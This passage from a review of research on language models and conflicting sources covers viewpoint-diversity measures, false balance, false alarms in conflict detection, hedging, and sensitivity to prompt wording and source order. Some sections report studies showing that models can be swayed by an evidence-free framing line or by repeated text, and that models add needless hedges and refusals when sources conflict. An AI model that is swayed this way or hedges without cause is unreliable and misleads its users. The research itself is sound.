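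For three models from the second half of 2025, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how people would rate the answers to the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. These predictions can be quite inaccurate. The same method ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among the original eight models, with a score 0.10 higher than the one from human ratings, which ranked it seventh.

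Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, and they leave the best way of eliciting more viewpoints to later work. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of people's views when the prompt revealed what the user believed. It measured coverage by breaking people's free-form answers into separate claims and checking how many a model's answer included.

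### Prompts that ask for several perspectives

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared prompts in *DebateQA*. Their data set has 2,941 debatable questions, each with a list of reference viewpoints. To build these lists, they retrieved three to five documents per question from web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the viewpoints and explained each one, and three annotators checked the results.

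Their measure of perspective diversity uses perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text more accurately. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely next words. The researchers give a small model the answer under test, followed by the request "Please restate." They then calculate its perplexity on each reference viewpoint. If the answer already contains a viewpoint, the model should predict that viewpoint easily, so a lower score is better. (The published formula adds up the perplexities, but the scores are so low that they must be averages.) Rankings based on this measure had a correlation of about 0.82 with people's rankings of the same answers.

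A second measure, dispute awareness, is the share of answers that explicitly say the question is debatable. A language model judges whether each answer does this, and the best one tested agreed with human labels 80% of the time.

The plain prompt asks only for an answer. The short instruction describes the question as debatable and asks for a comprehensive answer covering various perspectives. The long instruction adds four requirements, including evidence for each viewpoint and a conclusion with the model's own opinion. The table gives results for 200 questions.

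| Model | Diversity (lower is better): plain → short → long | Dispute awareness: plain → short → long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.91 → 2.13 → 2.09 | 91.5% → 95.5% → 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.63 → 3.14 → 2.35 | 86.5% → 92.5% → 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.42 → 2.58 → 2.51 | 85.5% → 93.5% → 98.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.16 → 2.78 → 2.76 | 85.5% → 91.5% → 96.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 4.71 → 3.40 → 2.88 | 76.5% → 92.5% → 96.0% |

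All five models improved on both measures, and most of the gain in diversity came from the short instruction. However, both instructions tell the model that the question is debatable, so it could score higher on dispute awareness by repeating the prompt. A real assistant would have to recognize that the question is debatable without being told. Cattan and colleagues' test with search results had a similar limitation when they supplied the correct category of disagreement.

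Longer answers probably account for part of the gain in diversity. The comparison of prompts didn't control for length, and a request for a comprehensive answer invites a longer one. When Xu and colleagues told models how long their answers should be in a separate test, longer answers generally did better on both measures. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shrank when the answers were equally long. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that prompting and fine-tuning both led to longer answers that combined information from several of a model's earlier, shorter ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the coverage measure to compromise statements among simulated lawmakers, warns that longer texts could inflate the scores.

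In a test with 100 questions, giving models the ten most relevant extracts from a web search improved viewpoint diversity for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reduced it for the three smaller open models. Qwen2 7B's score, where higher is worse, rose from 3.79 to 5.96. Limiting the search to trusted domains helped all five models slightly.

The models in these tests date from 2024. GPT-5.4 Mini, a much newer model, barely improved on ConflictScore with similar instructions. The two results are compatible because DebateQA and ConflictScore measure different things. Adding a paragraph for each side of a debate puts more viewpoints in the answer, which improves its DebateQA score, but those paragraphs may also contain more claims that some source contradicts, which would worsen CS-C.

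### False balance

An instruction to include several views can give a weak position the same standing as a strong one. In DebateQA's example of viewpoint extraction, the question is "How do crop circles form?" One extracted viewpoint attributes some of them to natural phenomena, and another says that extraterrestrial beings left them as signs. Annotators checked whether the documents contained each viewpoint and whether it addressed the question, and they removed unethical content, but they didn't check how strong the evidence was. If both viewpoints remained in the list, a model that explained crop circles correctly and ignored aliens would get a worse diversity score.

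Xu and colleagues also measure how evenly an answer divides its attention among the reference viewpoints. They estimate each viewpoint's share of attention, *w*, from how closely the answer resembles it. With *K* viewpoints, their index is:

DBI = (sum of *w*² − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

An even split gives 0, which the researchers treat as the most balanced result. If an answer had two viewpoints to cover and gave one of them 90% of its attention, it would score (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. An answer about crop circles that gave aliens half of its attention would therefore score as less biased than one that gave them a tenth. ConflictScore has a related weakness, because it gives a conspiracy website the same weight as an authoritative reference.

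Xu and colleagues warn that readers may take a wide range of views on climate change as evidence that all of them are equally valid, and that developers could use dispute awareness to reward models for presenting settled facts as open debates. They didn't test either effect on readers. The political study described earlier offers some evidence from users, who gave false balance as one reason for disliking an answer.

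Defenders of balance reply that leaving views out also does harm. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that a neutral-sounding answer may omit minority views, and that models which do this can distort public debate. Omission was common in their results. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when they counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models' answers represented it. They also found that models with higher coverage tended to seem less politically neutral to readers, so a developer who aimed only for apparent neutrality might reduce coverage. That correlation (−0.41) rests on seven models and could easily be due to chance.

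Another reply is to limit balance to reasonable views, but this depends on what counts as reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if a large part of the population agrees with it. A popular belief can therefore qualify without any evidence. Counting popularity is easier to defend for questions of value, such as how long a couple should be together before marrying, than for questions of fact, such as whether aliens exist or whether social media harms young people. The benchmark includes both kinds, and many political questions combine them. On gun control, for example, people disagree about how much gun rights matter and about whether stricter laws reduce violence.

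Filtering by evidence can also narrow the range of viewpoints. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on institutional websites may leave out marginalised, non-Western and dissenting views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that coverage needs to be paired with a check on validity, and that the coverage score depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

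An answer can include a weak view without treating it as equal to the others by saying how little evidence supports it. The long DebateQA instruction partly helps because it calls for evidence and the model's own conclusion. But it also requires "acknowledging the validity of other perspectives", which on crop circles would mean conceding something to the alien theory. Neither that instruction nor the detailed rules for ConflictScore reports call for comparing how strong the evidence is for each view.

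## Paired tests with and without a conflict: false alarms and accuracy

An instruction that makes a model report more disagreements may also make it report disagreements that don't exist. A test in which every question has a conflict can't reveal this, because a model that always replied "the sources disagree" would be right every time. Asking whether two passages conflict also hints that they do, so a model can score well on such a test just by answering yes.

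Several of the best-known data sets are limited because they consist mostly or entirely of conflicts. The main set in WikiContradict contains only contradictions, so *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports recall on it but not precision. Wang and colleagues tested their ConflictRAG system on three data sets, in which 100%, 75% and about 68% of the questions had conflicts.

The remedy is to add controls, which are similar questions whose sources agree. In the best design, each control is a copy of a conflicting item with the conflict removed, or the other way round. The useful figure is then a difference:

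discrimination = share of conflicts reported − share of controls reported as conflicts

Statisticians call this the Youden index. A perfect model scores 100 percentage points. A model that always answers yes, always answers no or guesses at random scores about 0.

Some models do go along with the hint. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted conflicting clauses into real workplace policies and used two models to look for contradictions. The first picked out pairs of clauses that might conflict, and the second confirmed or rejected each pair. The second model was told that the pairs were likely contradictions and that its job was to reject the false ones. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was the second model and saw only the two clauses, it confirmed all 50 of the contradictions inserted in a university's policies, which would have been a perfect score on a test without controls, but it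 also confirmed all 506 of the false ones.

### Wikipedia passages edited to agree

Hou and colleagues made controls for the 48 human-graded WikiContradict items by rewriting each pair of passages to remove the contradiction that affected the question. They then asked the models again whether the passages contained conflicting information. They also used the conflict-aware prompt to have the models answer the original questions from the edited passages. One person graded each reply.

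| Model | Conflict found, original passages | Agreement confirmed, edited passages | Discrimination (points) | Question answered correctly, edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.6% | 43.8% | 33 to 48 | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.1% | 47.9% | 25 to 31 | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 66.7% | 2 to 6 | 87.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 76.6% | 12.8% | −11 to 13 | 87.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2% | 83.3% | −13 to 2 | 85.4% |

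Discrimination is reported as a range because the grader marked some replies about the edited passages as partially correct. The lower figure counts as false alarms all replies that didn't confirm that the passages agreed, while the higher figure counts only replies marked incorrect.

GPT-4 recognised agreement between the edited passages in only 21 of 48 cases. In the others, according to Hou and colleagues, it made up reasons why they conflicted. They name GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as the worst models at recognising agreement, but their detailed results put Llama-2-70B far lower. The two Llama models found almost the same share of real contradictions, but only the controls show that Llama-2-70B reported a conflict about as often when there was none. Mixtral almost never reported a conflict, whether or not there was one.

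GPT-4 distinguished conflicts from controls mostly when the contradiction was explicit. It found 96.7% of explicit contradictions and failed to confirm agreement in half of the matching controls, a difference of about 47 points by the stricter count. For contradictions that required some reasoning, it found 76.5% but failed to confirm agreement in 64.7% of the controls, a difference of 12 points, or about two answers. Some false alarms may be less serious than they look, because the editing may have left differences that didn't affect the question, and a model could have flagged one of those.

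All five models still answered at least 85% of the questions correctly from the edited passages. GPT-4 could therefore answer correctly from pairs of passages and still claim, when asked directly, that many of those pairs conflicted. The conflict-aware answering prompt didn't ask for a verdict on whether the passages conflicted, so it pushed the model less toward finding a problem. Hou and colleagues didn't run the plain prompt on the edited passages, so it isn't clear whether the conflict-aware instruction reduced accuracy. They also accepted answers that included inaccurate extra information, as long as the main answer was right.

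### One false page among several that agree

Khatri and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 with the opposite procedure, adding a conflict to search results that agreed. They chose 96 queries from CONFLICTS that Cattan and colleagues' annotators had labelled as having no conflict. GPT-4.1 mini supplied a plausible wrong answer to each, such as a different name or date. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with the wrong one throughout a single search result and left the others, usually about eight, unchanged.

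The models had to sort both versions into the five categories of disagreement, one of which was "no conflict". The prompt was therefore less suggestive of a conflict than a yes-or-no question about one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the clean ones. It chose a category other than "no conflict" for 71.9% of the altered sets and 25.0% of the clean ones.

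The model identified misinformation in 50 of the 96 altered sets. In another 19, it reported a difference but attributed it to something other than misinformation. In the remaining 27, it classified the sources as agreeing, although one of them gave a false answer. Some of its 24 false alarms on the clean sets may be borderline cases, because differences in detail and complementary information are often hard to tell apart.

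Three of the cheaper classifiers in the same study were worse than Gemini at telling altered sets from clean ones. Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14 and Microsoft's Decision-1 each flagged a difference in 85.4% of the altered sets, but also in 41.7%, 51.0% and 58.3% of the clean sets, respectively. The gap between the two rates was therefore 44, 34 and 27 points, compared with 47 for Gemini. On the altered sets alone, all three would have tied with one another and ranked above Gemini.

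Gemini's 47 points fall within the range for GPT-4 on WikiContradict, but the tasks differed. GPT-4 was given two short passages and a question that directed it to the contradiction, while Gemini had to find one altered answer among about nine web pages. The similar results therefore don't mean that models stopped improving in the two years between the tests.

### What raises the number of false alarms

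Longer passages lead to more false alarms. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this with GPT-4o mini and the openings of 300 Wikipedia articles. The model compared each opening with a second passage made up of one to six claims. In one version of this passage, all the claims agreed with the article, and in the other, one claim contradicted it. With a single claim, the model found 85.3% of the contradictions and raised false alarms on 22 of the 300 consistent passages. With six claims, it found 84.3% and raised false alarms on 56. The extra accurate claims barely affected how often the model found the false one, but each gave it another chance to object by mistake.

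False alarms are an even bigger problem when a model is asked to search a whole document. Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick one policy document at a time and asked for every contradiction in it. The models found over 90% of the inserted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct. Someone checking the list would have had to dismiss seven or eight false reports for each real contradiction.

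Many of the false alarms in policy documents come from missing context. One clause may state a general rule and the next an exception, or one rule may apply to teaching staff and another to administrators. On a local government's policies, GPT-5.1 raised 29 false alarms when it judged pairs of clauses with no surrounding text, and 5 when it also saw the five clauses on either side of each clause. With the added context, it found slightly fewer of the real contradictions, 76 out of 100 instead of 81. On the university's policies, false alarms fell from 29 to 6, and it found the same number of real contradictions.

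Stricter wording doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system with a strict prompt for warnings shown alongside an answer. The prompt allows the model to report a conflict only if the subject, period and attribute are the same and the values can't both be true. On pairs of sentences that neither supported nor contradicted each other, the model reported a conflict 49% of the time with this prompt, compared with about 13% with the supposedly more lenient prompt that the system uses when it adds new documents. The system was also set to ignore reports made with low confidence, but this had no effect in tests on sentence pairs because the model rated its confidence at 0.85 or higher every time it reported a conflict.

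The best results come from the document-by-document labelling behind ConflictScore, in which the model is never asked whether there is a conflict. Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 1,280 claims with conflicting evidence and 1,013 without. The model detected 90.1% of the conflicts and correctly reported none for 97.7% of the claims without one, for a discrimination (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) of 88 points.

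Of its 23 false alarms, 13 were on contested questions, which made up only 79 of the 1,013 controls. The true error rate may be lower, because Liu and colleagues checked 50 of the model's errors of all kinds and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the data. Labelling every document separately is slow. A run of all 2,293 items with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours.

### How many warnings would be right

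Half of the sets in Khatri and colleagues' planted-source test contained a conflict, so about three-quarters of Gemini's reports of a difference were right (69 of 93). In ordinary use, conflicts are less common and more of the warnings would be wrong. The expected share of correct warnings is:

correct share = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of questions with a conflict, *r* is the share of conflicts the model reports, and *f* is the share of conflict-free questions on which it raises a false alarm. The table assumes 1,000 questions and uses Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates for reporting any difference (*r* = 0.719, *f* = 0.250).

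| Questions with a conflict | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (25%) | 180 | 188 | 49% |
| 100 (10%) | 72 | 225 | 24% |
| 50 (5%) | 36 | 238 | 13% |

Even if search results conflict 25% of the time, as QACC estimates, only about half of the warnings would be right. This figure is only illustrative, because the detection rates come from a different data set, with 96 planted errors. Real disagreements include differences of opinion, which may be easier to spot than one wrong name.

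An assistant could warn users only when the model chose the label "misinformation". If a quarter of the questions involved a conflict, this would produce about 130 correct warnings and 23 false alarms, so 85% of the warnings would be right. But it would miss nearly half of the planted errors, and it wouldn't warn about contested opinions or outdated figures at all.

Conflicts are much rarer than 25% in some collections. Sami and colleagues also looked for contradictions that were already in the documents. From 2,449 clauses of the US Defense Department's policies on civilian staff, their system produced 30 candidate contradictions, and two were real. None of the 184 candidate contradictions from the local government were real. The university's policies contained three contradictions, one of them between two policies that named different forms for reporting the same kind of discrimination.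 *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with conflicts over time within a model's own knowledge, which occurred in 2% to 7% of cases. At these rates, a detector with a fixed threshold either missed most of the conflicts or raised many false alarms.

### Correct answers with unnecessary hedging

Whether a conflict-aware instruction reduces accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Cattan and colleagues scored answer recall, factual grounding and expected behaviour separately. Answer recall is the share of answers that include the correct fact, measured on the 228 queries with a single right answer. Factual grounding is the share of an answer's factual sentences that the search results support. The table gives the average over their six models.

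| Prompt | Answer recall | Factual grounding | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.6% | 94.6% | 64.5% |
| One pass | 89.6% | 94.4% | 71.2% |
| Two steps | 89.3% | 93.6% | 73.5% |
| Correct category supplied | 89.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |

The prompts changed how the models presented their answers but had almost no effect on whether those answers included the right fact. The largest drop in any model's answer recall was 3 points, or about seven answers, for Gemma with the one-pass prompt. Khatri and colleagues found the same in their rerun, where answer recall stayed between 90.6% and 93.1% whether the answering model received no category, a predicted one or the correct one.

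Answer recall can't reveal unnecessary hedging, because an answer gets full credit for the right fact no matter what else it includes. One of the queries without a conflict is "Where do peaches come from?" Some pages explain that peaches originated in China. On another, someone recommends the peaches from a farm in Placerville, California. Suppose a model looking for disagreement wrote that sources differ, with some naming China and others California. The answer would pass on answer recall because it contains the correct fact, and it might well pass on grounding because it could cite a page for each place. But it would leave the reader less sure of something that no source disputes.

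On queries without a conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking gave the expected direct answer 78.4% of the time with the plain prompt, 74.7% with the two-step prompt and 71.0% with the one-pass prompt. There were 161 such queries, so the two-step prompt produced about six fewer expected answers than the plain prompt, and the one-pass prompt about twelve fewer. The difference of six could easily be chance, while the difference of twelve is harder to dismiss as chance but comes from one model and one automatic judge.

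The plain prompt already failed on more than a fifth of these queries, so instructions about conflict aren't the only cause of hedging. When the researchers told the model there was no conflict, the success rate rose to 90.1%. The extra hedging therefore probably comes from models wrongly identifying a conflict, or becoming less confident after considering the possibility.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what people ask. On contested questions, the two-step prompt raised the same model's score by 37.1 points, ten times what it lost on queries without a conflict. If an unnecessary hedge is as bad as a one-sided answer, and we ignore the other categories, the two-step prompt does more good than harm when there is more than one contested question for every ten without a conflict. For the one-pass prompt, there must be more than two for every ten. An assistant that mostly answers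 questions about opening hours or release dates might not get enough contested questions to justify either prompt, while one used for health or policy research probably would.

Cattan and colleagues' breakdown appears to be the only direct measurement of how much these instructions increase hedging. Shaier and colleagues also tested passages without a conflict, but their scoring ignored extra answers. Liu and colleagues saw small gains from an instruction on TruthfulQA, but multiple-choice tests like this one can't show hedging.

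Conflicting sources can also make a model decline to answer. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a paired test in which GPT-4o mini answered 200 questions from a collection of documents, before and after the researchers added revised versions containing wrong answers. With one method of ranking the passages, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 51.0%. The model repeated the wrong answer only 3% of the time, but refusals to answer rose from 32.0% to 42.5% and accounted for much of the loss. Counting only false statements would therefore have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

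Warning a model about conflicts doesn't reliably prevent such losses. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tested this by asking models to identify the location of scenes in images that contained misleading text. A warning about such text raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed from 14.2% to 49.0%, but lowered it for GPT-4o mini from 32.8% to 19.3%. Neither model improved at both noticing the conflict and identifying the correct location.

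## Sensitivity to wording, examples and source order

Whether two web pages contradict each other doesn't depend on their order or on how the question is worded. Researchers can therefore test how consistent a model's judgement is by keeping the facts the same, changing a detail that shouldn't matter, and comparing the results.

Researchers can measure the effect of a prompt change by comparing overall scores or by counting flips, the items on which the model's verdict changed. Counting flips is stricter because flips can cancel out in the overall score. If a change makes a model fail ten questions it used to get right and pass ten it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers are different. Hosted models don't always return the same output for the same input, so a careful test also repeats the original run to see how many flips occur when nothing has changed.

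### Four ways to ask about a conflict

Wang and colleagues tried three more wordings of their question to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the F1 for each wording, with the original in the first row.

| What the question asks | Detection, few-shot | Detection, chain-of-thought | Pinpointing, few-shot | Pinpointing, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge | 0.529 | 0.805 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
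| Whether the passage contradicts what the model already knows | 0.529 | 0.795 | 0.541 | 0.580 |
| Whether the passage is consistent with the model's knowledge | 0.734 | 0.784 | 0.143 | 0.671 |
| Whether anything in the passage is wrong, judging by what the model knows | 0.616 | 0.810 | 0.442 | 0.628 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance is stable overall. That is true of detection with chain-of-thought prompting, where the scores for the best and worst wordings differ by 0.026. The original wording's scores differ by up to 0.027 between this table and the main tests, so a gap of that size can appear without any rewording.

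With few-shot prompts, the best pinpointing score across wordings is almost four times the worst. Chain-of-thought prompting narrows the gap to 0.125, but that is still larger than the 0.086 between self-ask prompting and the tailored instruction in the main test. With the third wording, chain-of-thought prompting outscored all eight prompts from that test. The ranking of prompts for pinpointing therefore depends partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

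The third wording produced the best few-shot score for detection and the worst for pinpointing. It is also the only wording in which "no" means there is a conflict. In the main tests, few-shot prompting led the model to answer "no" too often when detecting conflicts and "yes" too often when pinpointing them. If these biases persisted when the question was reversed, the model would catch more conflicts in detection and miss most of them in pinpointing, which would fit the scores. This explanation is a guess, because the published results for the new wordings don't include precision and recall.

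Jev 1.13, a classifier from 2026, shows a similar tendency. When Khatri and colleagues asked it whether some of the search results were incorrect, its average probability for "yes" was above one half in all five categories, including the one where the sources agreed.

For distinct answers, the researchers varied the request itself. The scores show how often GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both answers correctly.

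| Request | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context and "your own knowledge respectively" | 27.8% | 49.5% |
| Answer from the context and "your personal understanding or expertise respectively" | 24.8% | 43.3% |
| Produce two responses, one derived from each source | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Produce two responses, each based solely on one source | 45.5% | 54.0% |

Some of these wording changes should affect the output, because the last two requests specify two responses, while the first two leave room for a combined answer. The few-shot scores suggest that a developer who wants two answers should ask for two. Results with chain-of-thought prompting depended less on the wording, probably because the examples already showed the model answering separately from memory and from the passage.

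Chain-of-thought prompting beat few-shot prompting in all twelve comparisons across the two tables, but its advantage in pinpointing ranged from 0.005 to 0.528. A researcher who tried only one wording could have found almost no benefit or a very large one.

The number of examples mattered less. On a subset of the data, scores generally levelled off at two examples. Further examples helped chain-of-thought prompting in pinpointing and few-shot prompting in giving distinct answers, but the gains stopped at about eight. Shaier and colleagues likewise got most of their improvement from a single example. Perhaps the examples mainly show the model what form the answer should take, which doesn't require many. These tests varied the number of examples, so they don't show how much the choice of examples matters.

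### Changing the order of the sources

Hou and colleagues swapped the order of the two Wikipedia passages in each of their 48 human-graded items and reported no position bias. With the conflict-aware prompt, Llama-3-70B's correct answers rose from 21 to 26 after the swap, Llama-2-70B's fell from 11 to 8, and the other three models' totals changed by at most one. Changes of this size could be due to chance, and only one person graded the answers to the swapped passages.

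However, this comparison couldn't have revealed the most obvious kind of position bias, which is always repeating the first passage. An answer that gives only one side counts as partially correct, whichever side it is, so a model with this bias would switch answers after the swap and still get the same score.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, measured which side models chose. They gave each model two passages written by a language model, one supporting an answer the model already knew and the other supporting a different answer. The model then picked from four options. Their score is:

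memorization ratio = answers matching memory / (answers matching memory + answers matching the conflicting passage)

For Llama-2-70B, the ratio was 93% when the passage that agreed with its memory came last, nearest the question, and 39% when the conflicting passage came last. Gemma 7B was the least affected of the four models compared, with ratios of 81% and 60%. Order can therefore largely decide which answer a model gives when it has to choose one, at least for models of that generation.

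Khatri and colleagues tested the effect of source order on 406 search queries with about nine results each. They shuffled the results twice and had Gemini 3.8 Flash repeat its classification of each query into one of five types of conflict. The model changed its answer on 9.4% of queries per shuffle, compared with 3.4% when the researchers reran the original order, so more than a third of the changes might have happened without shuffling. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points in one shuffle and 2.7 in the other, but either drop could be due to chance.

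The cheaper classifiers varied much more. Baseten's Mammoth-1 changed its answer on 5.4% of queries after a shuffle, and ScaleDown's Classify-1 did so on 42.1%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this problem, because Classify-1's accuracy fell by only 3 points in one shuffle and rose by 1 in the other. If an assistant used these labels to decide how to answer, one user could get a single up-to-date figure while another got a summary of a debate, just because the same pages were in a different order.

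### Removing the dates

Khatri and colleagues found no measurable difference when they removed publication dates, even though dates should help a model recognise outdated information. Without them, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and it recognised 37 of the 55 outdated cases instead of 38. Ranking the results by date for the model didn't help either. None of the 22 corresponding tests on the cheaper classifiers showed a significant change.

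The researchers suggest that models recognise old information from words in the text, such as "former" or "as of", and from the conflicting figures. They removed only the separate date attached to each result, so any dates within the pages remained. The models were also tested on naming the type of conflict, and they may need the dates more when they have to decide which of two figures is current.

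Models use information about time when they choose between sources. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes tests in which written summaries, numerical data and the output of external tools supported incompatible conclusions. Models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit statements about which source was reliable. They could also give too much weight to a forecast from an external tool, even when it contradicted direct evidence in the prompt.

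### More reasoning before the answer

Developers can often set how much a model reasons before answering. More reasoning didn't help with Khatri and colleagues' classification task. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70.0% of queries correctly at its lowest setting and 66.7% at its default setting, a loss of about 13 queries. Taken alone, this drop is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019), but the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. Turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its accuracy from 61.3% to 57.9%, which could easily be chance. It also raised the cost per thousand queries from $1.66 to $6.04 and the average wait from about 1.6 seconds to 9.6.

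Reasoning looks more useful when a model has to answer the question itself. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning on questions that require several documents. The version with reasoning did better overall. In 38.4% of the cases where it had the advantage, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information, and in another 27.7%, the version without reasoning had failed to identify the most relevant document. These percentages cover only the cases that reasoning improved, so they don't show how many conflicts it resolved overall or how often it made an answer worse.

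The results described earlier on reasoning are also mixed, so a developer can't assume that more of it will make a model better at handling disagreements. Reasoning slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers in Cattan and colleagues' test, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reported fewer conflicts than DeepSeek-V3 in Nachshoni and colleagues' test.

### Convincing a model without better evidence

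Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what makes a model side with one web page over another when the two disagree. They collected real pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Cattan and colleagues later took the controversial questions for their own study from this collection.

Each model received one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to give a one-word answer using only those paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The test paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, so position couldn't explain a high win rate.

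The researchers then edited the paragraphs that supported "yes" and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph, which should make little difference. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either did not help or lowered the win rate. But adding a single opening line stating that the text was about the question, which any web publisher could do, substantially raised the win rate, even though the line contained no evidence.

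Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models followed when paragraphs conflicted. Asking a model whether a source is convincing may therefore be a poor way to predict whether it will follow that source.

This test shows what influences a forced choice, since the models couldn't answer that the sources disagreed. Sometimes both paragraphs were right. When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, for example, one paragraph discussed African species and the other American ones. *MillStone* (2025) also objects that the prompts may have strongly biased the answers, because phrasing greatly affects the opinions that models express.

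Newer work shows that repetition can also persuade models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations, which the models had no knowledge of from training. The tables in each pair named different sources and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

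This preference reversed in all 13 models when the researchers included the social media user's table twice. The repetition moved the models' preferences by about 30 points on average, although it added no new source. Two identical tables from two different users moved them by about 34 points, while a single table with both users named above it moved them by only about 6. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

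Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources supporting each option, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of preference. Repetition is a practical concern for search assistants because a third of the Yuanbao answers described earlier relied on citations that came from a single origin.

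The models in this test chose an option without writing out any reasoning, so an assistant that compares its sources first might do better. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables named their sources.

### Telling a model to trust its own knowledge

An instruction can also make a model distrust a correct passage. *RECALL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to insert errors into passages about historical events and scientific terms. Some errors changed the answer to the question, while others changed a different part of the passage. Four open models then chose between the correct answer and a false one.

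On the questions about events, the models averaged about 94% with an accurate passage, 61% with no passage, and 14.2% with a passage that contained a false answer. Telling the models to trust their own knowledge if the passage contradicted it raised that last average to only 16.7%.

The same instruction lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 86.6% when the passage contained an error but still gave the right answer. On faulty passages like these, it would raise overall accuracy only if at least 63% of them had an error in the answer itself. For scientific terms, the instruction raised accuracy by 1.3 points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 2.8 points when the error was elsewhere.

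One passage correctly named Pierre Cauchon as the judge in the trial of Joan of Arc but dated the trial to 1432 instead of 1431. ChatGLM2 answered Cauchon without the instruction, but with it chose the other option, Jean d'Estivet, whom the passage didn't mention. The instruction seems to have made the model rely less on the whole passage, including the correct part.

The models had little relevant knowledge, since ignoring the passage would have given them a score of 61% on a two-option test, which isn't far above guessing. Even so, the instruction didn't bring them close to that score. Liu, Huang and colleagues also tried DoLa, a method that selects a model's words by comparing its internal layers, but it raised the average on false answers by only 0.25 points. Newer models still struggle to ignore a passage, as GPT-5.2 did in Sun, Bai and Dredze's test when the passage was plausible.

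Even accurate documents can lower a strong model's score when there are many of them. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) compares models' answers to difficult questions without documents and with a full set of related and irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 64.2 without documents and 53.7 with them. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on, fell from 49.3 to 40. The paper's explanation is that models often abandoned a workable line of reasoning from their own knowledge but failed to build a new one from the documents. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of contradictions, so the drop can't be attributed to conflicting evidence alone.

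## Instructions compared with training, feedback and changes inside the model

When a model is told to report conflicts but leaves one out, it may be unable to recognise the conflict, or the instruction may have failed to draw on an ability it has. Testing another method on the same model helps to distinguish these explanations. If that method works much better, the instruction was limiting the model's performance.

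Comparing instructions with training, feedback and changes inside the model requires care, because researchers usually score the last three on whether the model answers correctly. A model can do that without telling the reader that any source disagreed.

### Training on solved examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on solved examples of the task. The examples came from political science and the test items from geology, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising facts. Its F1 for detecting conflicts was 0.953, compared with 0.802 for the original model with the best prompt, a tailored four-step instruction. Given 1,000 altered and 1,000 unaltered passages, the fine-tuned model would catch about 930 conflicts and raise 22 false alarms, while the original model with that prompt would catch 728 and raise 87.

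GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore learn to catch far more of the altered passages than it had with any prompt, while raising few false alarms. But the researchers altered the passages in both subjects by the same methods, so the model may have learned to detect a swapped word that doesn't fit its sentence, without using its own knowledge. The comparison with prompting is also inexact, because the prompts' scores cover all 20 subjects and the fine-tuned model's cover only geology.

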